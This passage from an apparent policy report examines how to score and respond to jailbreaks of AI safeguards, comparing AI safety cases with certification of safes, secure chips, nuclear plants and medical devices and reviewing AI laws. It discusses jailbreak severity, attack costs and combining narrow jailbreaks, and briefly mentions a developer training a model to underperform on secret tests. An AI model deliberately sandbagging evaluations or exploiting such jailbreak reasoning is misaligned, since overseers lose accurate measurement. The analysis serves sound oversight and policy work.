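Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In two hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could. In a third, a jailbroken present-day model finds it. The capability gain and the level both drop to zero in that example because the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it, even though the model does the same thing in all three.

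A level is therefore valid only for the date of the assessment. The ban on lowering a score seems to apply within one assessment, since the Log4Shell level falls when a later scorer starts from a new baseline. Levels can also rise, because a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret and gets the full score as soon as someone posts it.

### Baselines, combinations and scorers

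The CJS scale, like uplift, counts only the help that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale that scores a jailbreak higher when it affects more models. The two scales are compatible because they deal with different situations. A jailbreak adds very little if it gets an answer from one model when ten others already give that answer to anyone who asks, but it helps attackers a lot if it gets the answer from ten models that would all normally refuse.

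On a scale like CJS, each of those ten developers could cite the other nine to score its own finding at zero. The baseline should include only what people can get without the jailbreak under assessment. As with uplift, a company shouldn't use another's weak safeguards to excuse its own.

Several narrow jailbreaks can also together give an attacker as much help as a universal one. Suppose an attack needs five kinds of help and a separate $200 jailbreak unlocks each. The claim that every jailbreak is "narrow or very expensive" is still true, but an attacker can get all the help for $1,000, even if a universal jailbreak would cost $50,000. The draft scale lets the scorer raise a jailbreak's level when it combines with other open findings to create a materially greater risk, but it should require the scorer to do so. The developer could list the steps on each route to harm, mark every step that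 an open finding unlocks, and treat a fully marked route as though a single jailbreak had unlocked all of it.

Who scores a jailbreak matters because a developer has a reason to score it low, while a researcher who wants a bounty or attention has a reason to score it high. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that, in an earlier dispute, Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim within days of the launch, saying the demonstration had not bypassed the classifiers. Even well-connected testers have little influence. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to FAR.AI but contest the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

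CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models, and then assess its severity. CNAS's four criteria mostly resemble Anthropic's but add depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation, or a long agentic task. Depth matters for the public assistant because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is of little use to a novice.

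Government scorers may also be biased, since officials are likely to face more blame for an attack than for a needless suspension. A safety case could name two scorers, at least one of whom the developer didn't choose. They would score the same evidence separately, and the safety case would report both scores. If the scores differ by a level or more, readers will at least know that the severity is in dispute.

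AI developers have not agreed on one scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had proposed a rating system covering capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria overlap heavily with Anthropic's. Until developers agree on a standard, a safety case that cites a severity level should name the scale, its version and the date of the score.

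### Rules to settle before release

The government chose the response to Amazon's finding three days after Fable 5's release, while the parties still disagreed about what the finding was. A developer can avoid much of this by writing its responses into the safety case. For the public assistant, the rules might look like this:

| Confirmed finding | Effect on the case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, expensive and private jailbreak | None, because the case allows for it | Repair it at the next regular update |
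| Narrow but cheap jailbreak | The cost claim fails for that kind of request | Block that kind of request within a day, then repair |
| Universal but private jailbreak | The case lapses for the whole domain | Close the domain to unvetted users within a day and measure the attack cost again |
| Universal and public jailbreak | The cost claim fails | Close the domain within hours, or withdraw the assistant |

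Several narrow jailbreaks that together unlock a route to harm would count as a universal one. The time limits here are illustrations, and a real developer should derive them from its risk estimate. In the earlier worked example, the stricter limit left the developer 11 days after a sudden break. For Fable 5, 18 days passed between the order and the end of the controls. Talks with the government probably took up some of that time, but users would still have been at risk during the talks if the model had stayed online. A developer with 11 days would have to restrict access first and repair the safeguards afterwards.

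The case must also specify when the developer's response time begins. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity", and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels 24 hours a day. This commitment is useful, but a developer can delay confirmation by disputing the severity. Response time should be measured from when the developer receives a working demonstration. If the scorers still disagree after a day, the developer should act on the higher score, since it has the burden of proof.

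Requiring a demonstration protects the developer from rumors. On July 4, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) relayed security researcher Vitto Rivabella's claim on X that a new attempt to jailbreak Fable 5 had succeeded. The article attributes the story to "a series of online rumors", which don't establish that the jailbreak was universal or that it obtained anything dangerous. FAR.AI's unsuccessful search for a universal jailbreak, announced on July 29 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, doesn't refute his claim, because it covered only a fixed collection of attacks. A claim like this should start an investigation, but if it were enough to suspend a model, anyone with a social media account could take a competitor's product offline.

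Graded responses work only if the developer has built the controls for them. CNAS lists several such responses, including repairing the jailbreak, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off the public entirely. Anthropic had no way to restrict access by nationality in June, so it had to shut out everyone. If the public assistant's developer wants hospitals to keep their access while it closes the biology domain to everyone else, it has to verify those hospitals before a safeguard is broken.

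One named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should have the authority to restrict the assistant without asking the sales department. Someone else should decide when to lift the restriction, because the team that made the repair will be inclined to think it works. Fable 5 returned only after outside evaluators had tested the new safeguards, and a safety case could make such testing a condition of return.

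Finally, the safety case needs an expiry date. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically" and promised to monitor whether the report's key points still held. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the dates that such reports cover. Coverage dates show how old the evidence is, but an expiry date also makes the case lapse unless someone renews it.

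Different claims can expire at different times. The proof that the email agent's interpreter follows its policy remains valid until somebody changes the code or the policy. A measurement of attack cost might expire after three months, or earlier if the developer changes the model, the classifiers or the price. A comparison with other models should lapse whenever one of them changes substantially. If the developer hasn't repeated the tests by the expiry date, the assistant should stop answering unvetted users' questions in that domain until the developer does.

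## How other industries certify protections that can be beaten

A determined attacker can beat the protections used in safes, secure chips, medical devices and nuclear facilities. Regulators and testing companies still certify these protections, but they limit the claim to a stated attack or attacker, and some also limit how long the certificate lasts.

### Safes

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes under UL 687, the *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (ULSE, 2005). Each class specifies a type of attack and how many minutes the safe must withstand it. A TL-15 safe withstands tools for 15 minutes and a TL-30 safe for 30, while a TRTL-30 safe withstands both tools and cutting torches for 30 minutes. Testers attack only the door and front face in these three classes. The suffix "X6" means they also attacked the body.

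The test clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe. If a drill bit breaks, the clock stops until the testers have replaced the bit, according to Dean Safe's *Truth About TL Ratings Commercial Security Safes*, so a real burglary would take much longer than the rating suggests. The tools include carbide drills, power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* explains that a TL-15 or TL-30 safe fails if the testers open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through the door or front face. For a lower class of home safe, American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes* describes a test in which two testers get ten minutes with hammers of up to 8 pounds and pry bars of up to 5 feet.

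A rating doesn't include the chance that a burglar will come. The owner has to compare the rated minutes with the time the police need to arrive, as nuclear security planners do with the response to their alarms. A TL-30 rating also doesn't show how long the safe would resist a burglar with a torch.

A safe keeps its label after it is sold, even if burglars' tools improve. The current edition of Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* dates from 2011, and a 2020 revision only updated the title page. Owners can accept this because a burglar with a better drill still has to take it to each safe.

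### Secure chips and other IT products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smartcards and payment terminals. The developer writes down what the product protects and against which threats. An accredited laboratory looks for ways to break the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's findings before issuing a certificate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets the rules for the European scheme based on the Common Criteria, doesn't allow developers to certify their own products.

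The laboratory scores each attack it finds by its attack potential, which combines five factors: the time the attack takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access it, and equipment. The standard's general method assigns points to each factor. Time, for example, ranges from 0 points for a day or less to 19 for more than six months.

Suppose a laboratory finds an attack on an encrypted storage device, and someone later publishes full instructions and software for it:

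| Factor | When the laboratory finds it | Points | After publication | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 4 | Less than a day | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Layperson | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted design documents | 3 | Public information | 0 |
| Opportunity | Brief access to the device | 1 | Brief access to the device | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 4 | Specialized | 4 |
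| Total | | 18 | | 5 |

A product's level depends on the easiest attack that works against it. If that attack scores below 10, the product fails at every level. A score of 10 is enough for levels 1 and 2, 14 for level 3, 20 for level 4 and 25 for level 5. The European scheme labels levels 1 and 2 "substantial" and levels 3 to 5 "high". With 18 points, the storage device qualifies for level 3. After publication, it would not qualify for any level, although the device itself had not changed. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) already discussed the problems that public knowledge causes for the calculation.

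The general method is too vague for some products, so specialists have adapted it. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, adds a factor for the number of sample devices an attacker needs. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* suggests values for software that keeps programs separate, which is close to what the email agent's interpreter does. In Europe, a product can normally reach level 4 or 5 only if it belongs to a category with an agreed evaluation method. A regulator that copied this rule would have to withhold its top grades from AI safeguards until evaluators agreed on how to attack them.

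A European certificate lasts at most five years, unless a national authority approves a longer period. The developer must promise that every unit it sells under the certificate is "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated.

If someone reports a new weakness, the developer has to analyze it and, where the method applies, calculate its attack potential. An attack that scores 18 doesn't threaten a level 3 certificate, because level 3 only covers resistance to weaker attackers, but the developer must keep monitoring it. An attack that scores 5 does threaten the certificate, so the developer must propose a repair, and if no repair is possible, the certification body withdraws the certificate. The body can also suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, or up to a year with a national authority's permission, and the developer has to tell its customers why.

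This procedure is much clearer than the one Anthropic and the US government had for Claude Fable 5. The certificate states in advance how strong an attack has to be before it no longer counts against the product, so evaluators can calculate whether a new attack counts. People can still argue about whether an attacker was an expert or merely proficient, but that changes the score by only three points.

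### Nuclear plants

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, defines the attackers that operators must be able to stop "with high assurance". This definition, called the design basis threat, describes the people who might try to sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material. The NRC has had one since 1979 and revises it as threats change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the 2007 revision included attackers who could split into several teams and enter at several points.

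A 2005 law requires mock assaults at each nuclear plant at least once every three years. An NRC staff paper describes how they work. Inspectors spend a week at the plant studying its defenses and writing attack scenarios. The mock attackers then have two weeks to rehearse, while the operator may object to anything unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. In the second week on site, the two sides fight with laser equipment and blank-firing weapons over a target set, a group of components the plant needs to prevent serious fuel damage.

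The inspectors call the exercise ineffective if the attackers "destroy" the whole target set and effective if the defenders prevent that. They call it indeterminate if something badly distorted the result, such as a serious mistake by the referees. AI evaluators could use the same category for a red-team exercise in which the grader failed or the testers lost access halfway through. Without that category, a developer might report that nobody broke the safeguards when they hadn't been properly tested.

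The mock attackers aren't fully independent. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, manages one of the two teams, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and advisors from the US Special Operations Command oversee both.

In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested in these exercises by 1998 failed to stop the attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security for the tests. About 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a critic of the NRC, but the agency's staff agree that the exercises keep finding weaknesses that aren't apparent from a plant's written security plans.

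One plant's record is weak evidence, however. Seven full rounds of exercises have taken place since the 2005 law. If a plant passed all seven, counting one test per round, we could be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate was below 35 percent. The combined record of all the plants is much more informative. An AI regulator would face the same problem with one large test per model, and could learn more by giving every developer a comparable test and pooling the results.

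In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency would stop running mock assaults after the current three-year round. It will instead observe one exercise that the operator conducts (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Under a wider set of changes, security inspections will take about half the resources they did before. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends these changes as a way to concentrate on the most important issues. Lyman argues that operators will have too many chances to tilt the exercises in their favor, and doubts that the change to the exercises is legal.

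Lyman's concern about independence is well founded. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declined significantly. But if operators design easier exercises, a plant's results could stay good while its security got worse, and the NRC would have lost its best means of noticing the decline.

The design basis threat also omits some real kinds of attack. Lyman points out that the NRC never required plants to defend themselves against jets or drones. A plant can therefore pass every exercise and still be vulnerable to the kind of attack that prompted the reforms.

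### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the cybersecurity of devices such as patient monitors and surgical robots before they go on sale. Its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on February 3, states that "no device is, or can be, completely secure". The guidance is not binding, but since 2023 a US law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for handling new vulnerabilities, supply patches and list each device's software components.

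The FDA holds that medical device manufacturers cannot estimate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modeling, though they can use past breakdowns to estimate how often a pump's motor will fail. It asks them instead to assess exploitability, meaning whether an attacker could use a weakness. They can assume the worst case or justify a milder assumption that will hold for the device's whole life. If a hired tester exploits a weakness, the FDA expects real attackers to become more able to do so as the device ages.

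The manufacturer writes the threat model, but the FDA recommends harsh assumptions, such as that the attacker already controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or replay any message on it. A containment claim makes the same kind of assumption about the AI model.

The manufacturer also arranges the testing. The test report should describe the testers' expertise, their independence from the device's designers, and the test's scope, length and methods. If an outside company did the work, the FDA asks for the original report, so the manufacturer can't submit only a favorable summary.

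FDA reviewers decide whether a manufacturer's documents give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure. No score or number of hours counts as a pass, and the reviewers' standard rises as attacks improve. In one of the FDA's examples, a new alarm system for a nursing station resembles an approved product but lacks the encryption needed to stop a recently discovered threat. The FDA would probably reject it unless the manufacturer supplied convincing further data.

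The FDA also asks how one attack could harm many patients. If all the bedside monitors on a network restart at once, a ward may not have enough staff to watch every patient. The email agent's developer should likewise have to explain what harm one message could do if it were sent to thousands of agents.

After approval, a medical device manufacturer has to patch ordinary vulnerabilities on a regular schedule and critical ones as soon as possible. The FDA recommends tracking how long each patch takes to produce and how long it then takes to reach devices in use. An AI developer could report the same two figures for jailbreak fixes.

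Assessing exploitability still involves some probability. The FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already on the market includes the "likelihood of exploit" in its assessment, because manufacturers need some way to decide which weakness to fix first. But with this approach, the public assistant's developer would not have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack each year, which is one of its least reliable inputs. In the earlier worked example, the developer could report that the safeguards reduce the chance of success per attempt from 5 percent to 2 percent, compared with 1.25 percent with no AI. Those figures would still depend on expert judgment about how much the answers help.

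### Attackers, numbers and expiry dates

The four regimes differ most in how they describe the attacker and in how long their approval lasts:

| | Safes | IT products | Nuclear plants | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the attacker? | UL, through a list of tools | The standard, through five factors | The NRC | The manufacturer, with FDA advice |
| Who attacks in the test? | UL's testers | An accredited laboratory | An industry-managed team under NRC oversight | Testers the manufacturer chooses |
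| What number results? | Minutes of working time | A score and a level | None | None for resistance, but patching times |
| When does approval lapse? | The rating has no end date | After five years at most, with rare exceptions | No end date, but a new exercise at least every three years | No end date, but a duty to keep patching |

None of the four results includes a forecast of how many attacks will happen. A safety case with a threshold for expected harm, like the example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, needs such a forecast, so in this respect it is more ambitious than any of these regimes. An AI regulator that found the forecasts too unreliable could instead use the older approach and require resistance to a stated attacker. The regulator would then have to choose that attacker well, because the developer would have no duty to prepare for a stronger one.

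An AI developer that writes its own threat model can pass by assuming a weak attacker, and two developers' results may not be comparable. If a regulator defined the attacker, as in the nuclear industry, every developer would have to meet the same test. For a novice attacker, the regulator would specify budget, skill and time.

### When an attack costs nothing to copy

A burglar who needs 30 minutes to open one TL-30 safe needs 500 hours to open a thousand. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak for an AI system, others can use it without repeating the work, so a rating in minutes would mislead buyers unless it applied only to the first break.

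The smartcard version of attack potential comes closest to solving this problem. Evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card, then add the two scores. Repeating an attack on a chip may still require laboratory equipment and manual skill, but the score for repeating a published jailbreak would be close to zero. A safety case for the public assistant should report both scores.

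The general scoring method would also need new point values, because any attack that takes less than a day earns 0 points for time. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and 7 hours to jailbreak another, but this 40-fold improvement adds nothing to the score. With 6 points for expertise and at most 1 for opportunity, both attacks score 6 or 7, so both models fail at every level.

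Scoring a public competition is harder still, because the result depends on whether the evaluator counts one participant's time or everyone's. Participants in Anthropic's public trial spent about 3,700 hours in total to find one universal jailbreak, an average of 11 hours each. An expert's 11-hour attack would get at most 1 point for time and score about 7 overall, so the system would fail. One expert working alone would need nearly two years to do all 3,700 hours of work, which would get 19 points for time and 25 overall, enough for the highest level. The total is the better guide to how long a lone attacker should expect to need, because the first of hundreds of people to find the jailbreak was probably lucky. But the developer can't use the higher score for a threat model in which hundreds of attackers work at once and share what they find.

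### When the product changes every month

The European rule that products must be identical to the certified one suits chips, which stay the same for years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) distinguishes minor changes, which need only some paperwork, from major ones, which need a new evaluation. Fixing an exploitable vulnerability is one example it gives of a major change, and a series of minor changes can add up to a major one.

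Applied to an AI assistant, the European rule would discourage the repairs that keep the assistant safe. A developer that retrains its classifiers daily, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, could need another evaluation each time. If an evaluation took three months, the developer could not keep its classifiers up to date and its certificate valid at the same time.

The FDA's approach fits better because the manufacturer submits its process for making patches along with the device. But one of the FDA's rules would be dangerous for AI. The FDA asks for less documentation when a change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and its examples include a new algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections unchanged. That is reasonable for a thermometer, but retraining the public assistant's model does the same and could change how the model responds to every harmful request. An AI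 regulator would have to treat a new model as a major change even if the developer altered nothing else.

### When attackers need less skill

A Common Criteria score depends on expertise being scarce. If an AI model could now do the expert's share of the 18-point attack on the storage device within a day, the attack would lose 6 points for expertise and 4 for time. Its score would drop to 8, and the device would no longer qualify for any level. This could happen without anyone publishing the attack or changing the device, and the certificate might still have four years left.

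The European scheme allows an unchanged product to be reassessed when the threats change, but somebody has to notice the change and start the reassessment. A five-year limit on certificates would be far too long for AI safeguards, because attackers can also use each new model.

Redefining the attacker for everyone at once can also be slow. The NRC revised its design basis threat in 2007, more than five years after the September 2001 attacks. An AI regulator could avoid this delay by defining the attacker in relative terms, for example as a novice with $30,000 and the best AI models available on the day of the test. The definition would then become stricter as models improved, without a new rule.

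AI testers can repeat their tests more easily than testers in the other industries. UL's testers may ruin a safe each time they test one, and a mock assault takes two weeks on site. An AI developer can rerun every known jailbreak on each new version overnight, using only some computing time. This would catch an update that reopened an old weakness, but finding new weaknesses would still take skilled attackers who adapt to the defenses.

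## What AI laws and standards ask developers to show

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, but none specifies how hard a safeguard must be to break. Some laws and standards require an outcome, such as resilience to attack. Others require a process for managing risk, a published document or a score on a test. A developer whose safety case relies on monitoring, containment or the effort an attack takes needs to know which kind of requirement applies, because it can make almost any argument in a published plan but cannot substitute an argument for a required test score.

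### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behavior by exploiting weaknesses. Protections must suit the circumstances and the risk. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. Prevention corresponds to a claim about the effort and resources an attack requires, detection and response to a claim about monitoring, and control to a claim about containment, so a developer could use all three claims.

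The Act leaves the details to technical standards, which European standards bodies were late in writing. Partly for that reason, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. Under the proposal, they could start as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and later still for AI built into regulated products.

Article 15 probably doesn't cover the public assistant, even if its knowledge of biology is dangerous, because "high-risk" refers mainly to uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The article would cover an email agent that ranked job applications, but probably not one that only answers mail.

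The public assistant's underlying model would come under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that year, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined.

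The chapter requires safeguards to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks. Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The explanation must include a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards, and must state the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. These conditions are equivalent to defeaters in a safety case, and the report is closer to a safety case than anything the American laws require.

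However, each developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and explains them to the regulator. Two developers could therefore assume very different attackers and both comply, as medical device makers can. The AI Office can question a weak threat model, but the public may see only a summary of the report.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate and how they use outside assessors. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

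A developer can rely on any kind of argument in its framework, even a poor one. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose the public assistant's developer publishes a claim that a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find, while its own testers keep finding one in ten hours. That claim could break the law even if the weak safeguard doesn't.

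New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a regulator could have tested in court whether a model created such a risk. The version agreed with the governor dropped the ban and follows California's approach, but it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

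### Washington's order and the unpublished framework

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

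The benchmark measures what a model can do. The order doesn't require safeguards, and its section on frontier models doesn't mention biology. A developer could not use a cost, monitoring or containment argument to change the designation, because safeguards don't change a model's hacking ability. The benchmark result would still be useful in a safety case, because it shows whether the developer can make an inability argument.

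An official confirmed on August 3 that the White House's voluntary AI testing framework was finished but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The testing metrics and start date were also undisclosed (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The administration had no plans to publish the framework, and only companies that might take part would know the details (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. It was still unpublished the next day (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

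Keeping test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could train its model to do badly on them and avoid the designation. That doesn't justify hiding the rules for interpreting the results. The NRC also keeps details of its design basis threat secret, but Congress and the public know that it exists, which plants must defend against it and how often the agency tests them. Outsiders can't tell whether a model that has been through the White House process met any standard.

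The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the process works as a licensing regime that Congress has not authorized. If so, companies have to meet requirements that neither their customers nor outside auditors can read. A developer could truthfully state in a safety case that the government had tested the model, but a reviewer should give that statement no weight without the results.

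The government does some testing outside the framework. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release. It also describes updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The center's work on Claude Fable 5 shows that its staff can test safeguards as well as capabilities, but the order doesn't require them to.

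### The White House accord

On September 29, the president and the heads of six AI companies signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
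3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

This process requirement has no legal force. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing self-regulation. The text leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

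The companies have since agreed on dates, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims for the board committee to meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

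The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the standards they need exist, and each company will write its own standards. Suppose the public assistant's developer adopts a standard requiring reviewers to read every serious alert within 30 days. An auditor could confirm that reviewers meet this deadline, and the control would count as "working", even though a novice could collect every answer in two weeks. The accord would be much more useful if the auditor also had to assess whether the standard was strict enough.

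### The main bill in Congress

The leading proposal for a federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), makes that distinction. Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July, and Lori Trahan supports it. A large developer would have to publish a risk framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards and practices are adequate.

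The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

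All three arguments could help a developer meet this test, because each is a way to show that the risk is small. But the test compares risk with benefits, which makes it much looser than a fixed limit on risk. Suppose the public assistant, with its safeguards, adds one attack every thousand years, and each attack kills 1,000 people, for an average of one expected death a year. A developer would easily pass by showing that the assistant's medical advice saved 100 lives a year, even though the annual chance of an attack is 10,000 times the annual limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues gave as an example.

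The verifiers would choose the evidence. To get a license, an organization would submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find the plan adequate. The organization could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. It could also lose its license if new technology made its methods obsolete. This is an improvement on the safe industry, where a safe can keep its label after newer tools have replaced the ones used to test it.

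The bill also partly prevents developers from using one another's weak safeguards as an excuse. It excludes information already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model), so a competitor's chatbot wouldn't count. However, another part of the definition covers weapons assistance only if it "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that an open model anyone can download makes its answers public. Congress could close this gap by excluding foundation models as a public source there too.

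Two of the bill's other definitions would leave out risks that matter to a safety case. A "critical safety incident" includes theft of the model's weights, loss of control and actual catastrophic harm, but not a jailbreak. If someone posted a universal jailbreak for the public assistant, it would not count as an incident unless it led to one of the listed events. The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. The bill would not cover a developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

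### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

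According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. A judge in Washington, DC, would decide whether to block it.

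This draft reverses the burden of proof in a safety case by requiring the government to show that the model is dangerous. A developer with no good evidence about its safeguards could keep its model on the market as long as the government had no good evidence either.

The word "imminent" causes more trouble for the public assistant. After a universal jailbreak appears, a novice may still need months to build a weapon, so the developer could argue that no attack is imminent. By the time an attack is imminent, the novice already has the answers and blocking the model achieves nothing. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this problem by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under that definition, a public jailbreak creates a present risk the day it appears, even if the harm is months away.

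*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it may make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days, which supports that argument. The same episode shows why a developer would want a judge to examine the evidence first. A judge could do that without an imminence test by letting a short suspension take effect and then requiring the government to justify extending it. Anthropic told reporters that it would revise part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

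Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His outline would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The outline doesn't specify what would count as proof that a safeguard works, but the waiting period could help by giving red teams time to measure how hard the new model's safeguards are to break before its abilities feed into the next one.

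### Three voluntary standards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, from February 2025, takes a developer through five steps. For the public assistant, they would look roughly like this:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, such as preventing a novice with $30,000 from getting enough help to make a biological weapon.
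2. Describe the safeguards and how they are supposed to achieve it.
3. Collect and document evidence that they are sufficient, including the gaps in that evidence.
4. Plan how to keep assessing them after release and what to do if they weaken.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan together are enough.

The principles describe a process for building an argument, which the developer could base on cost, monitoring or both, but they set no threshold for passing. Containment is less relevant because the principles concern misuse by a model's own users. A regulator that adopted the five steps would still have to specify the attacker and the acceptable risk. Otherwise, a developer could set an easy requirement in step 1 and meet it in step 5.

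FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, by Timm and colleagues, is much narrower. It covers a defined set of common jailbreak techniques and ways to combine them. A model meets it if its developer has deployed reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of these kinds reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

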